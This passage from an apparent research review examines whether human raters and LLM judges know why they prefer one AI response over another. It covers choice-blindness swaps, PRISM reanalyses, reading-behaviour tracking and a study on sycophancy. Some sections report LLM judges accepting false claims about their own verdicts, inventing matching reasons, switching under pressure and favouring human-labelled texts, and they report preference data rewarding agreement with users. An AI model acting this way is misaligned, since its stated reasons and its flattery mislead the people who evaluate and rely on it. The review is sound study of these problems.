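Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped text. More than a third fitted the response the person had chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. These raters' reasons were at least about the response they chose, though what they remembered of it may not have decided their choice.

These shares are less certain than the 91%. Language models sorted the justifications, and a manual check followed. A second review covered only the "displayed response" group and moved 13 justifications out of it, so 21% is more likely to be too low than too high. Wu also did not sort the 300 justifications that people wrote for their real choices. Some of those would probably seem to match the off-screen response by coincidence, since a remark such as "more detailed" fits one response or the other. Without that comparison,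 it is unclear how much of the 34.5% is due to memory.

Some raters noticed a swap but didn't mention it at the time. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, which brings the share of raters with some awareness to 40%. Grassi and colleagues similarly found that some participants noticed swapped photographs without saying so. The true share may be higher than 40%, because raters who criticised the displayed response without explicitly saying they hadn't chosen it were counted as not having noticed.

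Wu argues that for training it doesn't matter whether a rater missed the swap or noticed it and silently accepted the false choice, because both leave the same error in the data. But in an ordinary project nobody swaps the rater's choice, so the recorded choice is the real one. The distinction matters more when learning from the rationales, because a rater who is only playing along isn't mistaken about their own motives.

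### Why so many swaps went undetected

The page showed one response with no letter beside it, so raters had to recognise from memory a text they had read once. Many annotation platforms keep both responses in view, which would make a swap much easier to catch. Wu also required only that the two texts in a pair differ by more than about a tenth of their characters, so a few pairs may have been nearly identical.

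Many of the preferences were probably weak, too. Raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is low even for HH-RLHF. Its creators agreed with their own raters 63% of the time, and 300 other people agreed with the labels 59% of the time in an experiment by de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. Suppose that in every pair one response is generally favoured, and that each rater picks it with the same probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability

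$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

and agreement of 56.1% implies that $p$ is about 67%. If that also describes how a single rater would behave from one day to the next, the rater would pick the other response one time in three, and has little reason to be startled when it appears on the page. Low agreement could also come from people with firm but different tastes, though they should have noticed more of the swaps.

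The experiment shows that a rater can write a specific reason for a response they rejected moments earlier, as people did with the photographs. It doesn't show that rationales are uninformative, because raters normally explain the response they chose. For someone looking for new criteria, the vague justifications (35.5%) may be a bigger practical problem. The experiment used fifty crowdworkers who typed short comments, so it can't establish how common either problem is among trained raters who write 100 words.

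### False attributions and LLM judges

Wu gave a similar test to 15 LLM judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The next message named the response it had rejected as its preference and calmly asked what made that response stronger. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

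When a judge accepted a false claim about which response it had preferred, its reasons also changed. DeepSeek-V3 had called response A unhelpful and repetitive, but after a message stating that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear. Open disagreement had a far larger effect than false claims of this kind. When the message named the judge's choice correctly but argued that the other response was much better, the median judge changed its verdict in 91.4% of trials.

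The test was easier for the judges than for people, because a judge's first answer stayed in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated it with judges that had first given only a letter and no reasoning. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the 15 judges, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still rejected nearly every false attribution, and one accepted fewer than before. The paper's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not most of the judges.

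Wu also found that judges gave in more often when their first preference was "weak", which here means that it disagreed with the human label. A judge can disagree with people without being unsure.

A judge can correct a false attribution by reading the record of its verdict, so the correction does not show that it knows what produced the verdict. Language models generate each word from the text so far, so a rationale that follows a verdict is partly a response to that verdict. DeepSeek-V3's defence of A reads as plausibly as its earlier criticism of A.

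LLM judges are easier to test than people in one respect, because they can assess a second version of a response with no memory of the first. The rater in the tenant example can't judge a less candid version of response B afresh, but a researcher can run an LLM judge on both versions and see whether the verdict changes. If the judge cites candour but gives the same verdict when the candour is removed, that verdict did not depend on candour.

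### Authorship labels and the criteria that models name

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) directly varied one cause of evaluators' choices, the authorship label. They took 30 styles from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Evaluators picked the version that better matched the style. Some saw no information about authorship, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table gives the share who chose GPT-4's version.

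| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The label moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. But people gave only their choices, so the study can't show whether the label changed the criteria they would have named.

The models also explained their choices. In a second experiment, 14 models judged Queneau's texts against versions written by each of the 14. This produced 5,846 pairs of rationales in which the same model discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with the labels reversed. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of these pairs.

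Haverals and Martin had three language models code the rationales for six criteria, after two researchers tried out the coding scheme on 98 pairs. A criterion could change by dropping out of one rationale, or by appearing in both but favouring a different text in each.

| Criterion | Named in only one of the two rationales | Favours a different text when named in both |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules, such as metre | 17% | 30% |
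| Particular words and spellings | 7% | 31% |
| Natural voice | 41% | 25% |
| Clarity | 58% | 9% |
| Novelty | 73% | 13% |
| Fit with the genre | 28% | 29% |

Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of the reversals favoured the text with the human label. Chance variation would not favour one label so heavily. At least one criterion reversed in 96% of the pairs where the model changed its choice, but in only about 1% of the pairs where it did not. The reasons changed with the choice, as one would expect from rationales written after it.

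For the science fiction style, Claude Sonnet 4 cited Queneau's invented word "astrohelicoptering" as a sign of real imagination when the text was labeled human, but as excessive when it was labeled AI. Gemini 2.5 Flash first preferred Queneau's haiku for its imagery. With the labels reversed, it preferred a haiku by Mistral Nemo, another of the models, for supposedly keeping closer to the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. But Queneau's haiku follows that pattern exactly in Wright's translation, and Mistral Nemo's has four lines.

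Clarity and novelty seldom reversed, and Haverals and Martin suggest that these two criteria stay closer to the texts themselves. That may be right, but the models also dropped them far more often. Queneau's versions tend to be more inventive and harder to follow than the models', so a judge that picks Queneau can mention novelty, a judge that rejects him can mention clarity, and both will be describing the texts correctly. In the paper's counts, clarity appears in about 25% of the rationales under correct labels and 37% under reversed labels, while novelty falls from 13% to 8%. An analyst who counted criteria would conclude that the second set of judges cared more about clarity, when the actual change was in the label, which is not among the six criteria. Voice dropped out about equally often in either direction, which could be ordinary variation in what a model mentions.

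One exercise, a lipogram (a text that avoids a chosen letter, here "e"), offers a hint about people's criteria. Queneau's version in translation never uses the letter, while GPT-4's contains it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time under correct labels and 64% under reversed ones, and GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. Among people, the share choosing it fell from 39% to 18%. They may have kept applying a rule they could check, but with just over 30 people in each group, the drop could easily be chance. An experiment that randomised the labels and asked people for their reasons would test this explanation.

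### Preferences made on the spot

A label can sway a rater more easily when the rater has no firm preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often lack one, and that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind.

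In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses out of 100, the researchers found 44 cases where one person's scores for identical responses to identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Kind of rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: it depends on what comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
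| Measurement artefact: the person misread the text or task | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so the table can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. In a wider set of 683 comparisons between nearly identical exchanges, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20%. The sorting is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues define a non-attitude by content that gives no basis for a preference, and then find that inconsistent ratings of greetings are non-attitudes.

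Scores out of 100 may be less stable than choices between two responses. PRISM presented several responses side by side, so a person might score a greeting 10 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a cold one, even if they would always rank the three greetings in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

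A defender of the usual practice can reply that an unstable preference is still a preference. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference with log-odds of 1.1 in the choice model, and training on it is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues agree for constructed preferences, but they object that using the same model also means treating as preferences the answers of people who have none and variation caused by something irrelevant, such as wording or order.

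Repeated choices can separate these cases. Suppose a rater sees the same pair 20 times over several months, mixed in with other pairs, and A is on the left in half of them. A rater with a weak preference might pick A 15 times, about equally often on each side. Random guessing would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. A rater who always picks the right-hand response would choose A exactly 10 times, all when A was on the right. Most preference datasets contain one choice per rater and pair, so they can't distinguish these raters. Even with many raters, a 75% majority for A could mean that three quarters of them firmly prefer A, or that everyone leans slightly towards it.

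Rationales may be unusually informative about constructed preferences. The rater who scored the answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54 may have first found it balanced and later evasive. If so, a reason written each time could have been accurate, and the two reasons together would suggest two criteria to test, whereas the scores alone look like noise.

Discarding inconsistent raters is risky. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The scale may explain part of this difference, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency could therefore favour severe raters over careful ones.

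Held-out accuracy is a poor way to detect unstable choices. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the training labels for a small reward model, its accuracy on untouched pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. If people prefer A by 75% to 25%, reversing 30% of the labels changes the split to 60% to 40%, which still favors A. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs did much more damage than reversing the clearest 30%.

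### What reading behaviour can add

Researchers can also get evidence that doesn't depend on what people say by recording how they read. In the experiment by de Langis and colleagues, the text was blurred and raters had to move the mouse over it to read. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. They also skipped more words in rejected responses, mostly near the end.

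A record like this can rule out a rater's stated reason. Suppose a rater praises response B for warning about the scratched floor, and that warning is in B's last line. The warning can't have influenced the choice if the mouse never reached that line, but showing that the rater read it wouldn't prove that it did. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, so people may skip more than they usually would.

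Reading behaviour also helps identify weak preferences without asking anyone to choose twice. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who moved back and forth between the two responses disagreed with one another more often, while raters who reread a section agreed more often. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people over 1,800 choices between AI-generated images. The number of times people looked from one image to the other predicted with 66% accuracy whether they would report high confidence, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer.

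The same records predict the choice to some extent. Papadopoulos and colleagues predicted it with 68% accuracy without using the last place people looked, and with 76% accuracy from that last look alone. A person's gaze moved towards the chosen image about a second before they pressed the key, so a late look may reveal a decision already made. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 readers in *OASST-ETC Dataset* and also found different reading patterns for preferred and other responses.

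In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) worked outside the laboratory, recording mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 crowdworkers questioned language models about topics of their choice. Predictions of preference from the text alone were about 55% accurate, and adding the recordings raised this to 64%. The true gain may be smaller, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features from the whole dataset, including the comparisons they later used for testing. People also read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one, and the mouse followed their eyes closely only when a response was long enough to need scrolling.

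None of these records contains a stated criterion. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, one rater compared two answers to a question about flavourings for beef patties, lingered on an odd remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and then chose the answer that contained it. The remark may have amused the rater, or the rater may have tolerated it because the other answer seemed worse.

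## Stated priorities and actual ratings in the PRISM dataset

Swapping a rater's choice can expose a false reason, but it can't show whether people know what they care about in general. Psychologists test that with policy capturing, in which a person judges many cases described by the same few cues, such as loan applications that list income, debts and years in the current job. A regression estimates how much weight the person gave each cue, and researchers compare these revealed weights, or "policy", with the weights the person says they used. By the late 1970s, psychologists had fitted such models to the judgments of loan officers, admissions committees, literary critics and trout hatchery employees.

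### Cues and the qualities behind them

Policy capturing is associated with the lens model, a theory of judgment that the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical work in the 1950s. People often can't observe the quality they care about, so they infer it from cues. A lender, for example, may judge a borrower's reliability by how long they have kept a job. One cue may suggest several qualities, as when a long answer looks both better informed and more helpful. A quality may also have several cues, so an answer may look well informed because it is long, gives figures or sounds confident.

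In the tenant example, the rater infers candour from a cue, the sentence about the scratched floor. If asked what matters in an answer, this rater would probably say honesty. Suppose a researcher then counts warnings in many answers and finds that they hardly affect the rater's choices. The rater may be wrong about valuing honesty, or the number of warnings may be a bad measure of it. Anyone who compares stated and revealed weights has to separate these two explanations.

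### How well people know their own weights

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing*, reviewed a field of several hundred studies and found that the weights people said they gave to cues only partly matched the weights revealed by their judgments. People tended to spread their stated weights too evenly, overrating minor cues and underrating the few they relied on most.

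John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, complained that influential authors, including Nisbett and Wilson, kept repeating this gloomy view after newer research had failed to confirm it. In their first experiment, nine students learned to price diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat. After each of 100 guesses, a computer displayed the correct price, which it calculated as

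$$200 \times \text{cut} + 50 \times \text{colour} + 100 \times \text{clarity} + 400 \times \text{carat} + 500,$$

plus a small random error. The students then stated how important each attribute was. Over the last 50 diamonds, a typical student's guesses had a correlation of 0.80 with a regression model of those guesses and 0.70 with a model built from the student's stated weights. For three of the nine, the stated weights fitted poorly. John and Edwards concluded from this and a second experiment that people are aware of their cognitive processes.

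That conclusion is too strong, because the correlations can be high even when the weights are wrong. A student who weighted all four attributes equally would have made guesses that correlated at 0.73 with the correct prices, although carat counts eight times as much as colour. The students had also just received 100 rounds of feedback on four labelled numbers, whereas people who rate AI responses get no such feedback and have to pick out the cues themselves.

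Recognising a policy may be easier than stating one. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to pick their own policy out of a set that included other people's, and found more self-knowledge than comparisons of weights had suggested. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test with 32 British family doctors. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one a regression had derived from their prescriptions. This doesn't show how well the doctors knew their own policies, since they could have been good or bad at identifying both.

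A simple regression can also miss a rule that the person describes correctly. When Slovic studied two young stockbrokers, many analysts held that recent changes in a share's price mean nothing without the trading volume. A model that weights price and volume separately can't represent that rule. Raters may have similar rules, such as wanting a long answer only when the question is complicated.

### What PRISM recorded

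The PRISM dataset can be used to compare people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI responses. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected it in late 2023, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants first rated how important certain qualities were in an AI model, from 0 to 100, then held up to seven conversations with models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

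After the conversation, participants went back to the first answer they had scored highest. They rated how well it did on each quality and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it, and they wrote an open comment on the conversation.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 of the first answers, written by 21 models and scored by 1,396 people. It uses the seven qualities that appeared in both the opening survey and the questions after each conversation, and devises a measure of each that can be computed from the text.

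| Quality | Average stated importance | Text measure | Association with perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Absence of cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | 0.09 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Phrases that urge caution | −0.01 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "some people argue" | 0.08 |
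| Creativity | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 |
| Fit with the user's values | 54.2 | Similarity to the user's description of themselves | 0.02 |

The last column compares answers chosen by the same person. It gives the association between an answer's advantage on the text measure and the person's rating of it on that quality, with the other features held equal. Only the measures of fluency and diversity had a clear association. The weak associations for the others are unsurprising, since an answer can contain many figures and still be false, or contain many warnings that only make it tiresome to read.

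Chen and colleagues also measured five features that the survey had not asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or reassure the user, and language typical of refusals or disclaimers ("as an AI").

### The features people rewarded

To estimate the weights, they modelled the score $s$ that answer $j$ received in conversation $c$ as

$$s_{cj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_{cjk} + \mu_{m(j)} + \pi_{p(j)} + \varepsilon_{cj}.$$

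Each $x_{cjk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the answer, and $\beta_k$ is its weight. Each conversation has its own constant, $\alpha_c$, which absorbs whatever its answers share, such as a hard question or a generous rater, so the weights are estimated only from differences between answers to the same prompt. The terms $\mu$ and $\pi$ adjust for which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared on the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error.

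Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other things equal. Similarity to the prompt added 3.69 points, lists and headings 1.93, and the absence of defects 1.58. Refusal language lowered scores by 2.14 points, while cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05).

None of these weights is large compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation. The model's identity and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations. Adding the seven text measures raised that to 22.6%, adding only the five unsurveyed features raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. Most of what people responded to is missing from this list of features.

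The length result also applies only to a narrow range of short answers, so someone who prefers 80 words to 40 may still dislike 800. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, the models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words. The median answer in the reanalysis had 57 words, and a length cap cut off 12.9% of answers mid-sentence.

Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which removes differences between models. Length still had a positive weight in these comparisons, but only 1.84 points.

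The weights also depended on the request. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each additional standard deviation of prompt length and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in open-ended ones.

Length may be an unstated criterion, or it may be a cue for a criterion that was already on the list. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so someone who values factual answers might reward length for that reason. But they judged these qualities after they had scored the answer and finished the conversation, so the data can't show whether the perception came before the preference. They may have liked the longer answer first and then judged it more factual, as Nisbett and Wilson's students liked the warm teacher and then judged his accent more favorably.

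### Three ways to measure the same priority

If people know their priorities, those who care more about a quality should reward it more. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight vary with the person's stated importance, replacing $\beta_k$ with

$$\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik},$$

where $S_{ik}$ is how important person $i$ said quality $k$ was, relative to that person's other answers. Relative importance is more informative here because many people rate nearly everything close to 100. It leaves out 33 people who gave all seven qualities the same rating. A positive $\gamma_k$ means that stated priorities match behaviour.

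With the text measures, the average $\gamma$ was 0.09 (p = 0.30), too close to zero to be evidence of a match. Helpfulness was a possible exception, with an estimate of 0.69. If that estimate is right, similarity to the prompt would be worth about 4.4 points to someone who ranks helpfulness one standard deviation above their average priority, and about 3.0 to someone who ranks it one below. The result for helpfulness was not significant after correction for testing seven qualities, although it was when Chen and colleagues used absolute importance.

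Chen and colleagues then tried two other ways to measure each quality. One was a weighted mix of all twelve text features, with weights chosen to predict how participants had perceived the answers. The other used the reputation of the model that wrote the answer instead of the text. A model's reputation for a quality was the average rating on that quality that other participants gave its chosen answers. They built both measures from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each reputation that the raters' own priorities could predict.

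If other participants found one model especially factual and another especially fluent, someone who puts factuality first should score the factual model relatively higher than someone who puts fluency first. The ratings followed this pattern, with an average $\gamma$ of 0.93 using reputations and 0.42 using the weighted mix. The table gives the results when one regression includes all three measures.

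| Quality | Text measure | Weighted mix of features | Reputation of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Fluency | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Factuality | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Creativity | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Fit with the user's values | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

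Reputations did better than text measures in all 50 random splits of the participants. The weighted mix fell between the two but was not clearly different from either. The match was weakest for creativity and values, where the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. This is unsurprising for values, because participants rated whether a model reflected their own values, and those ratings are little evidence of whether it reflects someone else's.

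### Limited self-knowledge or poor measurement

The reputation results indicate that people have some idea of what they want from AI, though the text measures alone might have suggested otherwise. Most text measures were only weakly linked to people's perceptions, which suggests that the measures were at fault. When Chen and colleagues deliberately paired each priority with the wrong reputation, such as importance of safety with reputation for fluency, the average $\gamma$ was −0.06. So participants were telling these qualities apart to some degree.

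Models with a good reputation for one quality tended to have a good reputation for all of them. The average correlation between the seven reputations was 0.92. After Chen and colleagues removed this general reputation, the average $\gamma$ fell to 0.29, which was still clearly positive.

The comparison is also uneven because a reputation averages many people's views, which cancels out much of the noise. The weighted mix of features was very poor at predicting how any one person perceived an answer (correlations of 0.01 to 0.12), so a better text measure might match people's priorities as well as the reputations do. Chen and colleagues favor the explanation that people state priorities in terms of perceived qualities rather than concrete features, but they acknowledge that averaging may explain part of the result. An experiment could settle this by asking people about abstract and concrete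 qualities that judges have measured equally well.

Both explanations can be true of one person. Someone may correctly report that they value factual answers without knowing that length makes an answer seem factual to them. PRISM can't be used to test whether participants knew what made an answer seem factual to them, because nobody asked them.

### Reasons on sliders and requests in comments

Participants also used sliders to indicate why they had chosen an answer, and the results were similar to those for the stated priorities. The weight a participant gave to a quality as a reason had an association of only 0.03 with the answer's advantage on the matching text measure and 0.045 with its advantage in length. The association with the participant's own rating of the answer on that quality was 0.55. Participants who said they chose an answer for its creativity had usually rated it as creative,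 but its vocabulary was not necessarily varied.

The 0.55 figure is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. Participants used both sliders after the conversation to judge the same answer, and the sliders had nearly the same wording ("This response..." and "I chose this response..."). Someone who had just rated an answer as creative could easily give creativity as a reason for choosing it. Still, a rating for one quality predicted the reason for that quality far better than it predicted the reasons for the others, though safety was the least distinct.

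Open comments contained a different kind of information, and Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests in them for shorter answers ("too long", "should be more concise") and longer ones ("too vague", "needs more detail"). For each person, they subtracted the share of conversations with requests for longer answers from the share with requests for shorter ones, leaving out the conversation whose scores they were analysing.

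Going from 0 to 1 on this measure lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points. The average weight is 5.56, so a person who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length almost no weight, or slightly penalise it. Hardly anyone asked that often, and for someone who asked in one of five other conversations, the weight would fall by about 1.2 points. When Chen and colleagues counted only comments from earlier conversations, the link was smaller, at 3.50 points, but remained, so it doesn't depend on people describing what they had already done.

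Oddly, requests in the same conversation had no detectable link with the weight on length. This may be because people complain about the answer they picked. Someone who chooses the longest answer and then tires of it will ask for something shorter, which would hide the general pattern.

Raters' relative priorities on the seven sliders did not detectably improve predictions of how much weight they gave to length beyond what their comments already provided. The absolute importance they assigned on the sliders did improve them, mostly because people who said an AI should reflect their values rewarded length less. Chen and colleagues had not expected this and offer no explanation.

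Comments are more useful than sliders for finding missing criteria. PRISM's sliders could not have revealed that length mattered, because they covered only the qualities its designers had thought of. A rater who comments "too long" names a new quality, indicates the direction of the preference, and gives researchers something they can measure and test. A high score for "helpful" doesn't show what in the text made the answer helpful.

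The open comments' advantage may come from being concrete rather than from being free text. A slider for length might have worked just as well, but PRISM's participants weren't given one. Chen and colleagues suggest testing direct questions of this kind. But a designer has to know that length is worth asking about, and open comments are one way to find out.

Participants' stated priorities won't reveal everything that affects their ratings. Refusal language lowered scores by about as much as lists and headings raised them, yet the rules found complaints about refusals or evasion from only 3% of participants. The rules found mentions of formatting from 12%. Those participants may have cared more about lists, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

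### How many requests the rules missed

An independent coder read 222 comments and agreed with about three quarters of the requests that the rules had found. But the rules had caught only an estimated 22% of the requests for shorter answers and 18% of the requests for longer ones, mostly because people ask indirectly, for instance by wishing for more examples. Adjusting the counts for false matches and missed requests suggests that about one conversation in six contained a request for a longer answer and only one in a hundred a request for a shorter one. This imbalance makes sense because the models had been told to stay under 50 words.

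The check also covered few of the relevant comments. Chen and colleagues set aside some conversations to develop the rules and drew the coder's sample from the other 7,518, where the rules had found just 22 requests for shorter answers. Yet they report at least one such request from 7% of all participants, or nearly 100 people, so most of these requests must come from the conversations used to write the rules. The rules probably work better on those conversations than on new comments, but nobody measured the difference.

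Missed requests would usually make a real link look weaker, though Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed for any single estimate. Their analysis of comments is exploratory because they added it after drawing up their plan. The plan did include the test with text measures, and the test with reputations as a secondary check.

### Predicting a person's next choice

The link between requests for brevity and a lower weight on length is useful only if it improves predictions. Chen and colleagues built a model of what participants liked in general. It picked the higher-scoring answer in 65.8% of pairs from conversations not used to train it. They then added different kinds of information about each participant.

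| Added information | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Which models the person liked in other conversations | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| What the person wrote that they want from an AI | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Stated priorities, matched with reputations | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| The person's own estimated feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
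| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |

Adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, or one or two more correct predictions in every 1,000. With so many comparisons, even that gain could be due to chance. Some personal information made predictions worse, probably because the model learned coincidental patterns among the people in its training data. A more flexible model that used no personal information improved on the general model by 1.11 points.

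People still seem to differ in how much they favor longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people (in units of each person's own spread of scores). If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things equal. These people are hard to identify, because participants had a median of only six conversations. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation (0.02) with weights from the other half, and the correlation was nearly as low in simulations where people differed by the estimated amount.

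John and Edwards had 100 judgments from each student and only four cues, whereas PRISM has six conversations per participant and twelve features. That is enough to show whether stated priorities match behaviour on average, but not enough to show that any particular participant is wrong about themselves. People's reasons were still quite consistent from one half of their conversations to the other (0.55 to 0.76), but this doesn't show that the reasons were accurate, because someone can give the same false reason every time.

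Collecting more choices per person doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. For *LiteraryTaste* (2025), Chung and colleagues asked 60 readers about their taste in reading and then had each choose between 100 pairs of creative texts. Chen and colleagues report that the readers' stated preferences were of limited use in modelling their choices. Taste in fiction may be harder to describe than taste in answers to questions, so this result may reflect the subject matter more than how much data a researcher needs.

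### What happened when participants came back

Two years after PRISM, Kirk and colleagues invited its participants to try models adapted to their preferences, and 530 took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second was Llama trained on everyone's PRISM choices. The third had the same kind of training but also learned a short code for each participant from that person's choices. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its instructions, either basic demographics or a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's demographics, stated preferences and past conversations.

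| Model | Picked as best first answer | Average length of first answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's choices, with a personal code | 31.8% | 355 |
| Trained on everyone's choices | 28.5% | 355 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 306 |
| Description of the participant | 17.7% | 262 |

The length given for the two trained models is the average across both. The personal code added little, and its advantage in first choices was of borderline statistical significance. Most of the gain came from learning what people like in general, which agrees with the reanalysis of the older data.

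Models that received a description of the participant did worse than the ordinary model, probably mainly because their answers were shorter. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being picked by 1.57. At that rate, answers 44 characters shorter would have 0.82 times the odds of the ordinary model's answers, close to the observed 0.80. Length also accounts for most of the advantage of training on everyone's choices, though the model with a personal code kept some advantage after adjustment for length.

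Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Controlling for length, each extra point for specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher (out of 100), compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for acting like a friend. The trained models scored higher than the others on these three traits. PRISM's survey had no slider for sycophancy, which few people would list as a priority.

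Participants' judgments were often inconsistent, which limits how well anyone could predict them. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o, given a participant's profile and the transcripts, picked the favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. No test withheld the profile, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy came from the profile and how much from general patterns in which conversations people like.

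Participants' stated preferences hardly changed in two years, although the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. When participants saw the description of a good AI that they had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Slightly fewer than half edited it, mostly in small ways. Some of this stability may come from asking people whether they agree with an opinion presented as their own. The Argentinian voters were also shown answers presented as their own, and they left more than half of the altered ones uncorrected. A fairer test would ask people to write a new description before showing them the old one.

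## Finding the response features that predict choices

Chen and colleagues found the effect of length in PRISM by measuring the answers rather than by asking participants about them. Researchers can do the same with any record of choices, even one without rationales, and then compare the features that predict choices with the reasons raters give.

### Twenty-three named features

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human preferences teach AI assistants to agree with their users. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Claude 2 suggested features, and the researchers merged those with similar meanings. GPT-4 then compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, answering questions such as which response is more truthful or agrees better with the user's stated beliefs. They coded each answer as 1,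 −1, or 0 for a tie. A logistic regression estimated a weight for each feature with the others held equal.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was one of the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

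Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sixth of the data left out, and again with one feature removed at a time. Agreement remained among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Removing a known feature gives some idea of how sensitive the weights are to the choice of features, but can't show the effect of a feature that nobody measured.

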